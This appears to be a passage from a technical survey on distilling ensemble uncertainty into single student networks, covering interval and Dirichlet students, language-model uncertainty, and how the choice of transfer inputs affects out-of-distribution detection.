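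The intervals probably did not cause the poor calibration, since the mean-distilled student was no better calibrated. ECE also measures only the point prediction, because there is no agreed way to extend it to sets. But the student's point prediction, when read as a confidence, is still roughly as overconfident as an ordinary network's.

The study also included Dirichlet students, but these were a weak baseline, with an accuracy of 80.4% for ResNet-50. The mean-distilled student is a more useful comparison, and it did not always score lower than the interval student. With ResNet-18 networks on SVHN, the mean-distilled student's total entropy had an AUROC of 89.2%, compared with 88.7% and 88.8% for the interval student's epistemic and total scores. These differences are well within the variation between runs.

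In a smaller experiment, the networks classified microscope images of lymph nodes as tumour or not. The unfamiliar images came from hospitals with different scanners. Wang and colleagues discarded the most uncertain predictions first and measured the average accuracy on the rest. When predictions were ranked by the epistemic score, the student averaged 97.1% and the teacher 95.9% on the unfamiliar scanners, compared with 97.7% and 97.4% on the familiar ones.

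### How a student can outscore its teacher

A perfect copy of the teacher would have the teacher's AUROC under the same score. The interval student did better partly because the comparison used a different score for each. Wang and colleagues had already applied both scores to ensembles of five ResNet-50s in 2024, with no student involved. On SVHN, the AUROC was 89.6% with mutual information and 93.8% with the entropy gap. Changing the score therefore probably accounts for more than half of the ResNet-50 student's seven-point lead.

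The teacher's total entropy is harder to beat. The student's epistemic score outperformed it on SVHN by 2.0 points with VGG16 and by 1.8 with ResNet-50. On corrupted images, the student's score was 2.7 points better with ResNet-50 but no better with VGG16.

A single ResNet-50 has no members to disagree, yet it reached a higher AUROC on SVHN (93.6%) than the teacher's mutual information did (89.5%). So a high AUROC doesn't show that a student has learned the members' disagreement. The student is a different network that responds to unfamiliar images in its own way, and the softened interval lengths may also help it separate them from familiar ones. Testing whether the student copies the teacher would require measuring how closely their intervals match on individual images, which Wang and colleagues don't report.

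Their experiment with larger teachers also suggests that the student copies the teacher's intervals only loosely. With ensembles of 5, 15, 25 and 30 members, the teachers' detection improved steadily with size, but the students' showed no clear trend. Larger ensembles have more informative intervals. In the 2024 experiments, the entropy gap's AUROC on SVHN rose from 92.0% with three members to 95.8% with 25. If the students' detection came mainly from copying the intervals, it should show some of that gain.

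### More classes

The method has only been tested on problems with two or ten classes. Wang and colleagues expect problems with 100 or 1,000 classes, because the ensemble members assign most classes probabilities close to zero, which could destabilise the training of the interval lengths.

Squared error barely penalizes small errors spread over many classes, even when their combined effect is large. Suppose each of 1,000 intervals is 0.001 too long. The squared errors sum to only 0.001, but with $\beta=0.5$, the upper bounds together rise by 0.5. This can let a lot of probability spread over the unlikely classes and greatly raise the highest entropy in the set. The Dirichlet likelihood loss instead magnifies errors in tiny probabilities.

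Intervals can also be too narrow. One earlier kind of network learns its interval bounds from labels. In 2026, Wang and colleagues could not score it on CIFAR-100 because its intervals were so narrow that searching them for the highest and lowest entropy became very difficult.

That search also takes time, so for an ensemble trained on CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues shortened it by merging the less likely classes. Searching over all 100 classes took about 15 times as long as searching over ten, and raised the AUROC on SVHN from 78.8% to 80.6%. On the CIFAR-10 test set, the interval student ran in 2.26 seconds, compared with 2.22 for one ordinary network and 11.1 for the teacher. These times appear to cover only running the networks, not the search, so the full saving is smaller.

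### Intervals without an ensemble

Distillation still requires training an ensemble first, but the 2026 decalibration method of Hofman and colleagues needs only one trained network. For each class, the method adds a constant to that class's logit on every training example and finds how far the constant can move up or down before the likelihood of the training labels falls below a chosen fraction of its original value. Applying the largest upward and downward shifts to a new input gives the ends of the class's probability interval. Ensemble-based credal methods detected unfamiliar images slightly better, but they needed many times more training.

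This method has a limit that a distilled student avoids. If $t$ is the shift for class $k$, the new probability is

$$\frac{e^{t}p_k}{1-p_k+e^{t}p_k},$$

which depends on the input only through $p_k$. Two inputs with the same predicted probabilities therefore get the same intervals, even if one is an ambiguous digit and the other is not a digit at all. A distilled student can give them different intervals, because the lengths are separate outputs.

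Löhr and colleagues use the training data directly. Their method adds up how many training examples lie close to the input in the network's feature space, with nearer examples counting for more. If $\hat p$ is the mix of labels among those neighbours and $e(x)$ is their total weight, the plausible vectors are those with

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)\le\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{e(x)},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how implausible a vector must be to be excluded. With two equally common labels and $\alpha=0.1$, each class's interval runs from 0.39 to 0.61 when the total weight is 100, and from 0.11 to 0.89 when it is 5. The intervals widen by construction where similar training examples are scarce, whereas nothing in the distillation loss makes a student's intervals widen away from its transfer set. But this protection depends on the features, and an unfamiliar input that the network maps close to familiar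 ones will still get narrow intervals.

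## Distilling the uncertainty of language models

A language model is a classifier that runs once for each token it generates, giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picking one. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so distilling an ensemble of language models raises the same difficulty with many classes as before. It also raises two new difficulties. The uncertainty that matters usually concerns a whole answer rather than a single token, and few developers can afford to train a large language model five times to create a teacher ensemble.

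### Uncertainty over a whole text

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small uncertainties compound. If a model gives each of 20 tokens a probability of 0.95, the whole text has a probability of only 36%. Researchers can't compute the entropy over all possible texts exactly, because a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens allows about $10^{92}$ 20-token texts. Instead, they sample a few texts and combine the uncertainties at each position.

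A student whose confidence is calibrated at each step of a task can still be miscalibrated about the task as a whole. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* about agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, reports 90% confidence at each, and gets each one right in 90% of runs. Its confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated, but the chance that all ten are right is 35% if the errors are independent, 90% if they all occur in the same runs, and zero if every run contains exactly one error.

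Lin and colleagues found that errors at different steps were linked in real agent runs of up to 50 steps. They also found that averaging over all stages of a run hid overconfidence that appeared only in the late stages.

A student that outputs a separate spread of the ensemble's predictions at each position doesn't record which member made which prediction from one token to the next. The same is true in simulated rollouts of dynamics models.

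### Cheaper teachers, and what they lose

Most teachers for large models start from one pretrained network and vary something small. A common choice is the low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has less than 1% as many parameters as $W$.

Laplace-LoRA fits a normal distribution around a trained adapter's weights and draws many adapters from it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes two related methods. BLoB learns the mean and covariance of the weights during fine-tuning, and Training-Free Bayesianization converts a trained adapter into a Bayesian one without retraining. Other teachers keep the weights fixed and vary the prompt, or sample many answers to the same prompt.

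These savings cost a lot of disagreement. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured an ensemble's spread by how much pooling the members' predictions lowers their loss. For small disagreements this is close to mutual information. They trained small models that share the first part of their training and then see the remaining data in different orders. If $s$ is the shared fraction, the fraction of spread lost, compared with fully separate training, was about

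$$0.857\,s^{0.445}.$$

Ensemble members that share half of their training lose about 63% of the spread that independent models have, and by extrapolation, sharing 90% loses about 82%. When the members split 62.5% of the way through training, adapter pairs had a quarter to half the spread of pairs that kept training all their weights. Combining that ratio with the formula gives roughly 8% to 15% of the spread of independent models. The members of an adapter teacher built on a finished pretrained model share even more of their training, so the teacher probably has little disagreement to pass on.

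Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried a penalty that rewards members for differing. It raised the spread, but mostly by making the individual members worse.

Across several families of language models, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced disagreement among separately trained or closely related models by about 17% to 37%. The error that the models share, which disagreement cannot reveal, fell faster. In larger models, disagreement therefore seems to reveal a larger share of the two combined, although the size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text is.

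### Modelling logits instead of probabilities

Ryabinin and colleagues got a Dirichlet student to train on translation by replacing the ensemble members' predictions with a single target Dirichlet. *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (Fathullah, Xia and Gales, 2023) trains the student to predict the distribution of the members' logits rather than their probabilities.

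Adding a constant to all of a member's logits doesn't change its probabilities, so two members can give identical probabilities and still have very different logits. The method therefore first subtracts $\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$ from each member's logits. A token with a probability of one in ten million then has a logit of about −16, which is easy to work with.

For each token $k$, the student outputs the centre $\mu_k$ and scale $\sigma_k$ of a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. The loss for one member is the average over tokens of

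$$\frac{|z_k-\mu_k|}{\sigma_k}+\ln\sigma_k .$$

If three members give a token logits of −1.0, −1.2 and −2.0, the best centre $\mu_k$ is their median, −1.2, and the best scale $\sigma_k$ is the average distance from it, 0.33. The gradient for $\mu_k$ has size $1/\sigma_k$ no matter how far off the student is, so a bad starting guess harms training less than under the Dirichlet likelihood. On a toy problem with only three overlapping classes, training diverged for the Dirichlet student but not for the Laplace student.

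Each token also has its own scale, so the student can represent disagreement about some tokens and agreement about the rest, which a Dirichlet distribution can't do. The extra outputs raised the student's size from 60.9 to 77.8 million parameters. Fathullah, Xia and Gales also add the ordinary mean-distillation loss to make training reliable. To measure uncertainty, they sample sets of logits and treat each set as the output of an ensemble member.

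The main teachers were snapshot ensembles, which save five copies of a model during one training run. They took 1.5 times as much training as a single model, compared with five times for a deep ensemble. The models translated English news into German, and the table shows the AUROC for telling news from three other kinds of text. The scores use mutual information, except for the mean-distilled student, which provides only total entropy.

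| Model | Medical articles | Reddit comments | Specialised Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 61.9 | 63.7 | 44.0 |
| Snapshot ensemble (teacher) | 62.6 | 63.1 | 47.4 |
| Mean-distilled student | 48.0 | 64.6 | 31.3 |
| Dirichlet student | 57.1 | 65.6 | 36.2 |
| Laplace student | 73.1 | 66.8 | 48.8 |
| Deep ensemble with fitted Laplace | 72.1 | 56.1 | 55.4 |

The Laplace student beat its teacher on all three kinds of text, though it was still no better than chance on the Wikipedia articles. The last row shows the result of fitting a Laplace distribution to the deep ensemble's logits at test time, without a student. On medical text, this step alone accounts for most of the student's lead, so the gain there comes largely from the shape of the distribution. On Reddit comments, the same step made detection worse.

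Text length probably matters too. Translation models grow more confident as a sentence goes on, so the ensemble gave longer sentences lower uncertainty, even when they were unfamiliar. The student's total uncertainty was almost unrelated to length. It was also much higher than the ensemble's, so the student detects unfamiliar text better than the ensemble but only loosely reproduces its uncertainty. A larger English–Russian model showed the same pattern, with an AUROC of 63.4% on medical text compared with 53.2% for a deep ensemble.

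### Softmax and Dirichlet students for text classification

Classifying a text needs only one prediction from a few classes, so the plain Dirichlet likelihood works again. In July 2025, Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk tested it in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, using Mistral 7B, an open language model, as both teacher and student. They used two teachers, a weighted ensemble of about 10 to 20 prompts and Laplace-LoRA with 10,000 samples. For each teacher, they trained a softmax student on the average prediction and a Dirichlet student on the individual predictions.

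The four datasets were Amazon product reviews, SST2 (short texts labelled by sentiment), YouTube comments and Yahoo questions sorted by topic. The table gives percentages for the prompt teacher.

| Dataset | Accuracy, teacher | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, Dirichlet | ECE, teacher | ECE, softmax | ECE, Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 95.9 | 95.7 | 95.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| SST2 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 95.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
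| YouTube | 87.5 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 9.7 |
| Yahoo | 59.3 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 19.4 | 12.3 | 4.2 |

The Dirichlet student ran 11 to 36 times faster than this teacher. With the Laplace teacher, the Dirichlet and softmax students were about equally accurate, and the softmax student had the lower ECE on three of the four datasets. So a Dirichlet output isn't needed for good calibration on familiar text.

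For the unfamiliar-text test, the models learned only from Amazon reviews, and the other datasets served as unfamiliar inputs.

| Unfamiliar text | Average epistemic uncertainty, teacher | Same, Dirichlet student | AUROC, teacher, epistemic | AUROC, Dirichlet student, epistemic | AUROC, softmax student, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 47 | 82 | 45 |
| YouTube | 0.08 | 0.03 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
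| Yahoo | 0.13 | 0.08 | 92 | 95 | 83 |

The Dirichlet student detected unfamiliar text at least as well as its teacher, but not by copying the teacher's disagreement. On SST2 the teacher did no better than chance, so its disagreement had nothing useful to copy. On YouTube the student's epistemic uncertainty was less than half the teacher's. Its aleatoric uncertainty was more than three times the teacher's (0.57 against 0.17) and was the better detector, at 99%. The Yahoo scores are hard to interpret because entropy can reach 2.30 nats on Yahoo, which has ten classes, but only 0.69 on Amazon, which has two.

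The output's design also limits the student's epistemic uncertainty. The output parameters are always above 1, so with two classes the student's mutual information can't exceed 0.193 nats, whereas an ensemble whose members confidently split between the classes can reach 0.693.

Another experiment shows that ECE is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty. Nemani and colleagues fixed the total concentration at five times the number of classes for every input, which removes nearly all of the student's ability to be more epistemically uncertain about one text than another. ECE on SST2 still improved, from 1.9% to 0.3%.

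In *Dist2ill*, Zhao, Tsang and colleagues (2025) tested how well calibration holds up as questions become less familiar. They distilled a BLoB teacher, averaged over ten samples, into a single softmax student. They trained both on elementary science questions and then tested them on other exams. The table gives ECE in percent, with an ordinary fine-tuned model for comparison.

| Questions | Fine-tuned model | Teacher | Student |
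|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 9.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Other science exam, easy | 10.8 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Other science exam, hard | 14.5 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| College chemistry | 32.5 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| College physics | 38.4 | 12.8 | 15.7 |

The student kept most of the teacher's advantage even on college questions, which it answered correctly only about 40% of the time. This is encouraging for mean distillation under moderate shifts. But every question had a correct answer among the options, so the test doesn't cover inputs outside the task.

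A second version of the method avoids repeated sampling when the student is used. The teacher answers each mathematics problem many times, and the student learns to write several candidate answers in one pass, with a small extra network assigning each a probability. On the MATH-500 problems, a 4-billion-parameter student had an ECE of 9.0%, compared with 3.2% for sampling 100 answers and 16.4% for treating a single answer as certain. The student was less accurate than the original model, with at least one correct candidate on 79.8% of problems, while the original model got 83.6% right with one answer. The target also differs from an ensemble's disagreement, since variation among one model's answers mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

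### Several small models instead of one student

In *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (February 2026), Park, Yeom and colleagues keep a small ensemble of "draft" models, which some systems use to speed up a large model by proposing tokens for it to check. They train six drafts with 3 billion parameters each to imitate a target model with 8 billion, and use them to estimate the target's epistemic uncertainty at each token.

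The estimate is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,p)$ over the drafts, where $q_k$ is the prediction of draft $k$ and $p$ is the target's average prediction over plausible weights. By the same rule as for a Hydra student with identical heads, this equals the drafts' mutual information (the variance) plus $\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p)$ (the bias), where $\bar q$ is the drafts' average prediction. For example, if two drafts output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) and the target's average is (0.6, 0.4), the variance is 0.032 nats and the bias is 0.092, for a total of 0.124. Another distilled model approximates $p$, since computing it directly would take many runs of the target.

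The bias term is large whenever the drafts imitate the target badly, even if the target has no epistemic uncertainty. The method assumes that the drafts behave like samples of the target's plausible weights, but a draft may differ from the target only because it is a weaker model.

Park, Yeom and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to compare three ways of making the drafts differ. They took the "true" uncertainty from three copies of the target with random noise in their weights, so it is itself a rough estimate.

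| Drafts | Error (RMSE) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.327 | 0.878 |
| Different starting noise, same data | 0.317 | 0.916 |
| Different starting noise and data | 0.314 | 0.918 |
| Different data only | 0.204 | 0.917 |

With random starting noise alone, the drafts converged to nearly the same predictions and the variance term almost vanished. Random starting weights are enough to make the networks in an ordinary deep ensemble differ, but those networks are trained from scratch, while these drafts all start from one pretrained model with noise added. Training each draft on a separate part of the data cut the error by 38% but hardly changed the ranking. Adding starting noise to the drafts trained on separate data removed nearly all of the gain, which differences in data alone can't explain.

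The drafts detected wrong answers about as well as running the 8-billion-parameter model three times with perturbed weights, with an AUROC of 78.4% against 78.2%. Untrained drafts scored 78.5%, so distillation improved calibration but not detection. Six drafts and one pass of the target need 26 billion parameters' worth of computation per token, compared with 24 billion for the perturbation method, although another table in the paper gives the ratio as 0.75. With 1-billion-parameter drafts, the total falls to 14 billion and the AUROC to 77.8%. The method adds little computation only if a system already runs several drafts.

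### Training on one sampled answer

Developers often distil a language model by sampling one answer per prompt from the teacher and training the student to reproduce it, without using the teacher's probabilities. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, found that this narrows the student's distribution. When they distilled GPT-2 into a smaller model on biomedical questions, the student's answers varied clearly less than the teacher's.

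Suppose the teacher gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%. If the training set contains only A for that prompt, a student that fits the prompt perfectly gives A every time. Many similar prompts with different sampled answers would pull the student back towards 70%, so the loss of variety should depend on how closely the student fits each prompt. In a separate experiment with fixed teacher answers, Cui and Pei found the students' answers slightly more varied than the teacher's, so distillation doesn't always reduce variety.

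They tested three remedies. The first trains the student on several sampled answers per prompt, the second averages the teacher's answers, and the third combines the teacher's and student's estimates, giving more weight to the one with the lower variance. For example, if the teacher's variance is 4 and the student's is 1, the teacher gets a weight of 0.2.

| Training | Match between teacher's and student's variability ($R^2$) | Similarity to correct answers |
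|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.071 | 0.319 |
| Five answers | 0.138 | 0.353 |
| Five answers, averaged | 0.144 | 0.365 |
| Five answers, weighted by variance | 0.152 | 0.365 |

Using five answers roughly doubled the match, but the match was still weak. A student fine-tuned without a teacher reached 0.151. Averaging and weighting were also designed partly to make separately trained students agree with one another, which is a different goal from giving each student the teacher's full range of answers.

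### Treating the teacher's doubt as a fault

Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (September 2026), in *Distilling What Matters*, instead hold that a student should not inherit its teacher's epistemic uncertainty. When the teacher is unsure, ordinary distillation makes the student spread its probability over many poor continuations, which can overwrite correct knowledge the student already had.

Their method estimates mutual information for both models by randomly switching off units and comparing the resulting predictions. It skips a training update when the teacher's uncertainty is unusually high compared with its own past values and the student's is not. A second component adjusts the loss for each token. Where the teacher is less confident than the student, it uses the reverse KL divergence, which lets the student concentrate on the most likely tokens.

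The method is meant to produce a small model that writes better text and makes fewer things up, and it helps with that. A 1.5-billion-parameter student solved 73.9% of GSM8K problems, compared with 72.2% for the best competing method. There is weaker evidence that the skipped updates are the harmful ones. The teacher's answers scored 25.2 out of 100 for factuality when the rule skipped the update and 28.6 when it didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant.

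On one set of instructions, the teacher's mutual information averaged 0.52 and the student's 0.077. Sengupta and colleagues count this gap as a success, but for anyone who wants the student to flag the inputs the teacher would have flagged, it is a loss of about 85% of the signal.

Which view is right depends on whether the student is correct where the teacher was unsure. If it is, its confidence is justified. But in the main instruction-following tests, the students averaged only 18.5 to 33.8 out of 100 for factuality, so low uncertainty in these models is weak evidence that an answer is true. A developer who uses this kind of distillation to improve text quality would need another way to flag possible errors, such as the original teacher's uncertainty.

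## Choosing the inputs to distil on

A student learns how the ensemble's members behave only from the inputs in its transfer set, whatever form its output takes. Most of the image students described so far learned from the ensemble's own training data, where the members mostly agree. This is the main reason students lose the ensemble's disagreement far from that data, and better inputs can recover some of it.

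### Why training leaves the student's output open elsewhere

A distillation loss is an average over the $N$ inputs in the transfer set:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\text{members' outputs at }x_i,\ \text{student's output at }x_i\big).$$

This formula doesn't include the student's outputs at inputs outside the transfer set. Training still changes those outputs, because the same weights produce all the student's outputs, but only as a side effect of fitting the transfer set.

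A transfer set of training inputs also has few examples of high disagreement. Suppose the members disagree noticeably on 500 of 50,000 images. A student that outputs low disagreement for every image is wrong on only 1% of them. It can do better by learning to recognise the 500, but these are often borderline cases, such as a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog. The features it learns from them may not respond to an image unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a house number.

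The student's behaviour on other inputs therefore depends heavily on the student's design. In one experiment, Park and colleagues trained every model on CIFAR-10 images and used mutual information to detect three sets of unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Model | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 94.0 | 86.0 | 94.0 |
| Separate small students | 90.9 | 80.0 | 79.6 |
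| Hydra | 71.8 | 66.4 | 67.1 |
| Dirichlet student | 84.3 | 84.3 | 84.6 |
| Latent factor model | 93.6 | 83.6 | 82.9 |

The students' scores on SVHN range from 71.8% to 93.6%, although they all learned from the same images. The latent factor model almost matched the teacher there, but on TinyImageNet every student scored at least nine points below the teacher.

### The spiral experiment

Malinin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in two dimensions, where one can plot the uncertainty at every point. Their dataset has three classes, each a spiral arm that starts at the centre and gets noisier and further from the other arms as it extends outward. The classes overlap in some regions. The teacher was an ensemble of 100 networks with different random starting weights, trained on 1,000 points per class.

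A Dirichlet student distilled on the same points reproduced the teacher's aleatoric uncertainty and correctly separated it from epistemic uncertainty near the data. But its epistemic uncertainty was clearly too low in some regions far from any training point.

To make the student's uncertainty match the ensemble's far from the data, Malinin and colleagues sampled points from a thick ring around the data, at some distance from it. They added these points to the transfer set with the ensemble's outputs as targets. The student's uncertainty then followed the ensemble's there too.

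The ring reduced accuracy only slightly. The Dirichlet student's error rate rose from 12.47% to 12.50%, or about one more mistake per 3,000 points, and a mean-distilled student's rose from 12.39% to 12.41%. Both rates stayed well below the 13.21% of a single network and close to the ensemble's 12.37%.

The experiment shows that the student could represent the ensemble's disagreement far from the data once it had training examples there. But the ring surrounded the data, so the regions where the student improved were on or near inputs it had learned from. The result doesn't show what a student trained on half a ring would do on the other half, or how the student behaves well beyond the ring's outer edge.

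Surrounding the data is also practical only in a few dimensions. On a circle, six evenly spaced points put one within 30 degrees of every direction. In $d$ dimensions, the same coverage takes at least $2^d$ points. A small CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, so it would need more than $10^{900}$ points. Most of those directions lead to meaningless noise, so a transfer set for images can reasonably ignore them, but the spiral experiment doesn't show how to choose the directions that matter.

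### A bound that grows with distance

Park and colleagues give a mathematical version of the same problem for their latent factor model. Let $p_x$ be the true distribution of the members' predictions at $x$, let $\hat p_x$ be the student's version of it, and let $x_{(1)}$ be the transfer input nearest to $x$. Then

$$d(\hat p_x,p_x)\ \le\ d\big(\hat p_{x_{(1)}},p_{x_{(1)}}\big)+C\,\lVert x-x_{(1)}\rVert ,$$

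where $d$ is the total absolute difference between two probability densities. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most 2.

The bound holds when the mean and covariance functions are Lipschitz, for both the student and the process that generates the members. Moving the input of a Lipschitz function by a distance $r$ changes its output by at most a constant times $r$.

The bound follows from adding three differences. The student's distributions at $x$ and at the nearest transfer input, $x_{(1)}$, differ by at most a constant times the distance between the two inputs. At $x_{(1)}$, the student's distribution differs from the true one by the first term of the bound. The true distributions at $x_{(1)}$ and $x$ differ by at most another constant times the same distance, and $C$ is the sum of the two constants.

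With a suitable student network, the first term shrinks to zero as the number of ensemble members grows. The second term doesn't depend on the number of members. If $C$ is 0.5, the second term is 0.5 for an input at distance 1 from the transfer set and 2 for an input at distance 4. The largest possible difference between two distributions is 2, so at distance 4 the bound rules nothing out. Nobody knows $C$ for a real trained network, so one can't calculate the distance at which this happens.

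The theory doesn't guarantee that the student is right far away. An upper bound can't prove that the student is wrong there, but the holes in the spiral experiment show that it can be.

Park and colleagues use the bound to recommend transfer inputs that resemble the test data, since these reduce the average distance from a test input to the transfer set. This is good advice for accuracy on familiar inputs. But the inputs that matter for an alarm are rare and far from the test data, so the guarantee is weakest for them when the transfer set is chosen this way.

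### Training data or held-out data

The simplest alternative to the teacher's training data is other data from the same source, on which the members disagree more.

Park and colleagues compared the two on the Boston housing data, which has 506 examples. They trained the teacher on 45% of the examples, kept another 45% for distillation, and tested on the remaining 10%. They also tried mixup, which blends pairs of inputs.

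| Transfer set | Typical error (RMSE) | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's training data | 3.23 | 2.63 |
| Blends of training data | 3.59 | 2.80 |
| Held-out data | 2.88 | 2.48 |
| Blends of held-out data | 3.18 | 2.61 |

Held-out data gave the best student. Using only 40% of it still gave a lower error (3.07) than using all the training data. But reserving data for distillation leaves less for the teacher. In the paper's main experiment, the student reused the 90% of examples that the teacher had trained on and reached an error of 2.67. On this small dataset, giving the teacher more training data seems to have helped more than distilling on held-out inputs. Unlabelled inputs avoid this trade-off where they are available, because distillation doesn't need labels.

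In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison with image classifiers. They split the CIFAR-100 training set in half, trained ensembles on one half, and distilled the average prediction on either half or both. Students distilled on the other half matched the teacher's predictions more closely and were better calibrated, but were less accurate, than students distilled on the teacher's training half. Distilling on both halves combined these advantages.

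Both comparisons tested students only on in-distribution data. Ensemble members disagree more on held-out data than on training data, but both come from the same source, so held-out data still gives the student no examples from regions far from the training data.

### Auxiliary data

Auxiliary data fills some of those regions with real inputs from other sources. Malinin and colleagues added CIFAR-100 images to the transfer set for CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 images to the sets for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. This improved the Dirichlet student's detection of unfamiliar images on the two CIFAR tasks but not on TinyImageNet.

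They treated the auxiliary images exactly like the others, with the ensemble's outputs as targets, so nobody had to decide which images were unfamiliar. This is an advantage over methods that train a network to be uncertain about every auxiliary image. For example, CIFAR-10 has a truck class, and CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks. A network trained to be uncertain about all CIFAR-100 images would be trained to be uncertain about a clear picture of a truck, while a distilled student learns whatever the ensemble members output for it.

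Auxiliary data can also help a mean-distilled student, though the benefit depends on the task. On CIFAR-100, it raised the AUROC for detecting LSUN scenes by total entropy from 73.8% to 80.6% and lowered the ECE from 8.2% to 1.9%. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC hardly changed, going from 89.0% to 88.6%.

Evidence is mixed on whether auxiliary data makes the student worse. For the Dirichlet student on CIFAR-10, it lowered the error rate from 7.3% to 6.9% but raised the ECE from 1.0% to 2.2%. Stanton and colleagues found that adding out-of-distribution images or random noise made their students worse on every measure, but they tested only on in-distribution images, where auxiliary data is least useful.

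The main weakness of auxiliary data is that it covers only some kinds of input. Malinin and colleagues tested on image collections that were not in the transfer set, which is a fair test of generalisation. But like the transfer set, these collections contained photographs of scenes and objects, so success on them doesn't show that the student would be uncertain about a medical scan or the output of a broken camera.

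### Perturbing inputs to make the members disagree

Another approach is to alter the training inputs so that the ensemble members disagree about them, but random noise does this poorly. In 2021, Nam and colleagues found that Gaussian noise left the disagreement of a CIFAR-10 ensemble almost unchanged. They suggest that most random directions in image space lead away from anything that resembles an image and have little effect on the outputs.

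Their method instead calculates a direction that changes the outputs. For each training image, it picks one member $r$ at random and draws a vector $w$ with one random number between −1 and 1 per class. The altered image is

$$\tilde x=x+\eta\,\frac{\nabla_x\big(w^\top p_r(x)\big)}{\big\lVert\nabla_x\big(w^\top p_r(x)\big)\big\rVert},$$

where $p_r(x)$ is the member's prediction and the step size $\eta$ is 1/255, so the change is too small to see. If $w$ is 0.9 for cat and −0.6 for dog, the step pushes the chosen member towards cat and away from dog. The other members usually respond to the same step in other ways, and their predictions spread out. The student then learns to match every member on the altered image.

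Training on points around each training image also teaches the student how the ensemble members' outputs change near that image.

The students were BatchEnsembles, whose members share most of their weights. The table gives results on CIFAR-100 with an ensemble of four large networks as the teacher. The last column gives an estimate of how many separately trained networks it would take, as an ensemble, to match the student's performance.

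| Transfer set | Accuracy | NLL | Equivalent ensemble size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 80.5% | 0.744 | 1.58 |
| With Gaussian noise | 80.4% | 0.761 | 1.38 |
| With diversifying perturbations | 81.9% | 0.674 | 3.30 |
| Teacher, for comparison | 82.5% | 0.661 | 4 |

The perturbations closed most of the gap between student and teacher. On CIFAR-10 the gain was smaller, from 2.02 to 2.49 equivalent networks, with no improvement in accuracy. The members of the CIFAR-10 students also disagreed more on test images. On SVHN digits, the CIFAR-100 student's predictions had an entropy of 2.07, close to the teacher's 2.09. But this is total entropy, so it doesn't show how much of the uncertainty came from disagreement.

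Choosing inputs on which the ensemble members disagree more doesn't always improve distillation. Nam and colleagues also tried adversarial perturbations, which push an image towards a wrong classification. On CIFAR-10, these lowered the student's accuracy from 94.0% without perturbation to 93.3%. The members' outputs on such images are diverse but often wrong, and the student learns to reproduce the mistakes.

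In 2022, Nam and colleagues pointed out a weakness of this method. It calculates the direction from one member and assumes that the others will react strongly to it, which doesn't always happen. It also ignores the student, which may already match the members' disagreement on the altered image. Their new method picks two members $i$ and $j$ at random and moves the image in the direction

$$\nabla_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_i(x)\,\big\|\,p_j(x)\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_i(x)\,\big\|\,q_j(x)\big)\Big],$$

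where $q_i$ and $q_j$ are the predictions of the corresponding parts of the student. The step raises the disagreement between the teacher's members and lowers the disagreement between the student's. It therefore finds inputs on which the student still has the most to learn.

They tested each part of the idea on CIFAR-100, with an ensemble of four smaller networks as the teacher and LatentBE, which merges its members after training, as the student. The last column gives the NLL after temperature scaling, which divides a network's logits by one constant to correct its overall confidence.

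| Perturbation | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | NLL after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 12.4% | 0.993 | 0.837 |
| 2021 method, larger steps for confident predictions | 79.3% | 11.5% | 0.955 | 0.840 |
| Raise the teacher's disagreement | 79.4% | 8.4% | 0.861 | 0.819 |
| Also lower the student's disagreement | 80.0% | 6.7% | 0.792 | 0.772 |

Taking the student into account clearly helped, but the total improvement in NLL fell from 0.201 before temperature scaling to 0.065 after it. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from correcting overconfidence, which temperature scaling could have done without any perturbation. The 2021 method helped much less here than in its original experiment, which used larger networks.

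On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the new method lowered the student's ECE from 32.1% to 20.8%, while the teacher's was 11.4%. Training took 5.3 hours instead of 3.3, because each perturbation requires extra passes through the networks.

LatentBE provides no measure of disagreement, but the perturbations also improved a student that kept its members separate, lowering its NLL from 1.035 to 0.818. Nam and colleagues found that their students' total entropy on unfamiliar images was closer to the teacher's, though total entropy again doesn't isolate disagreement.

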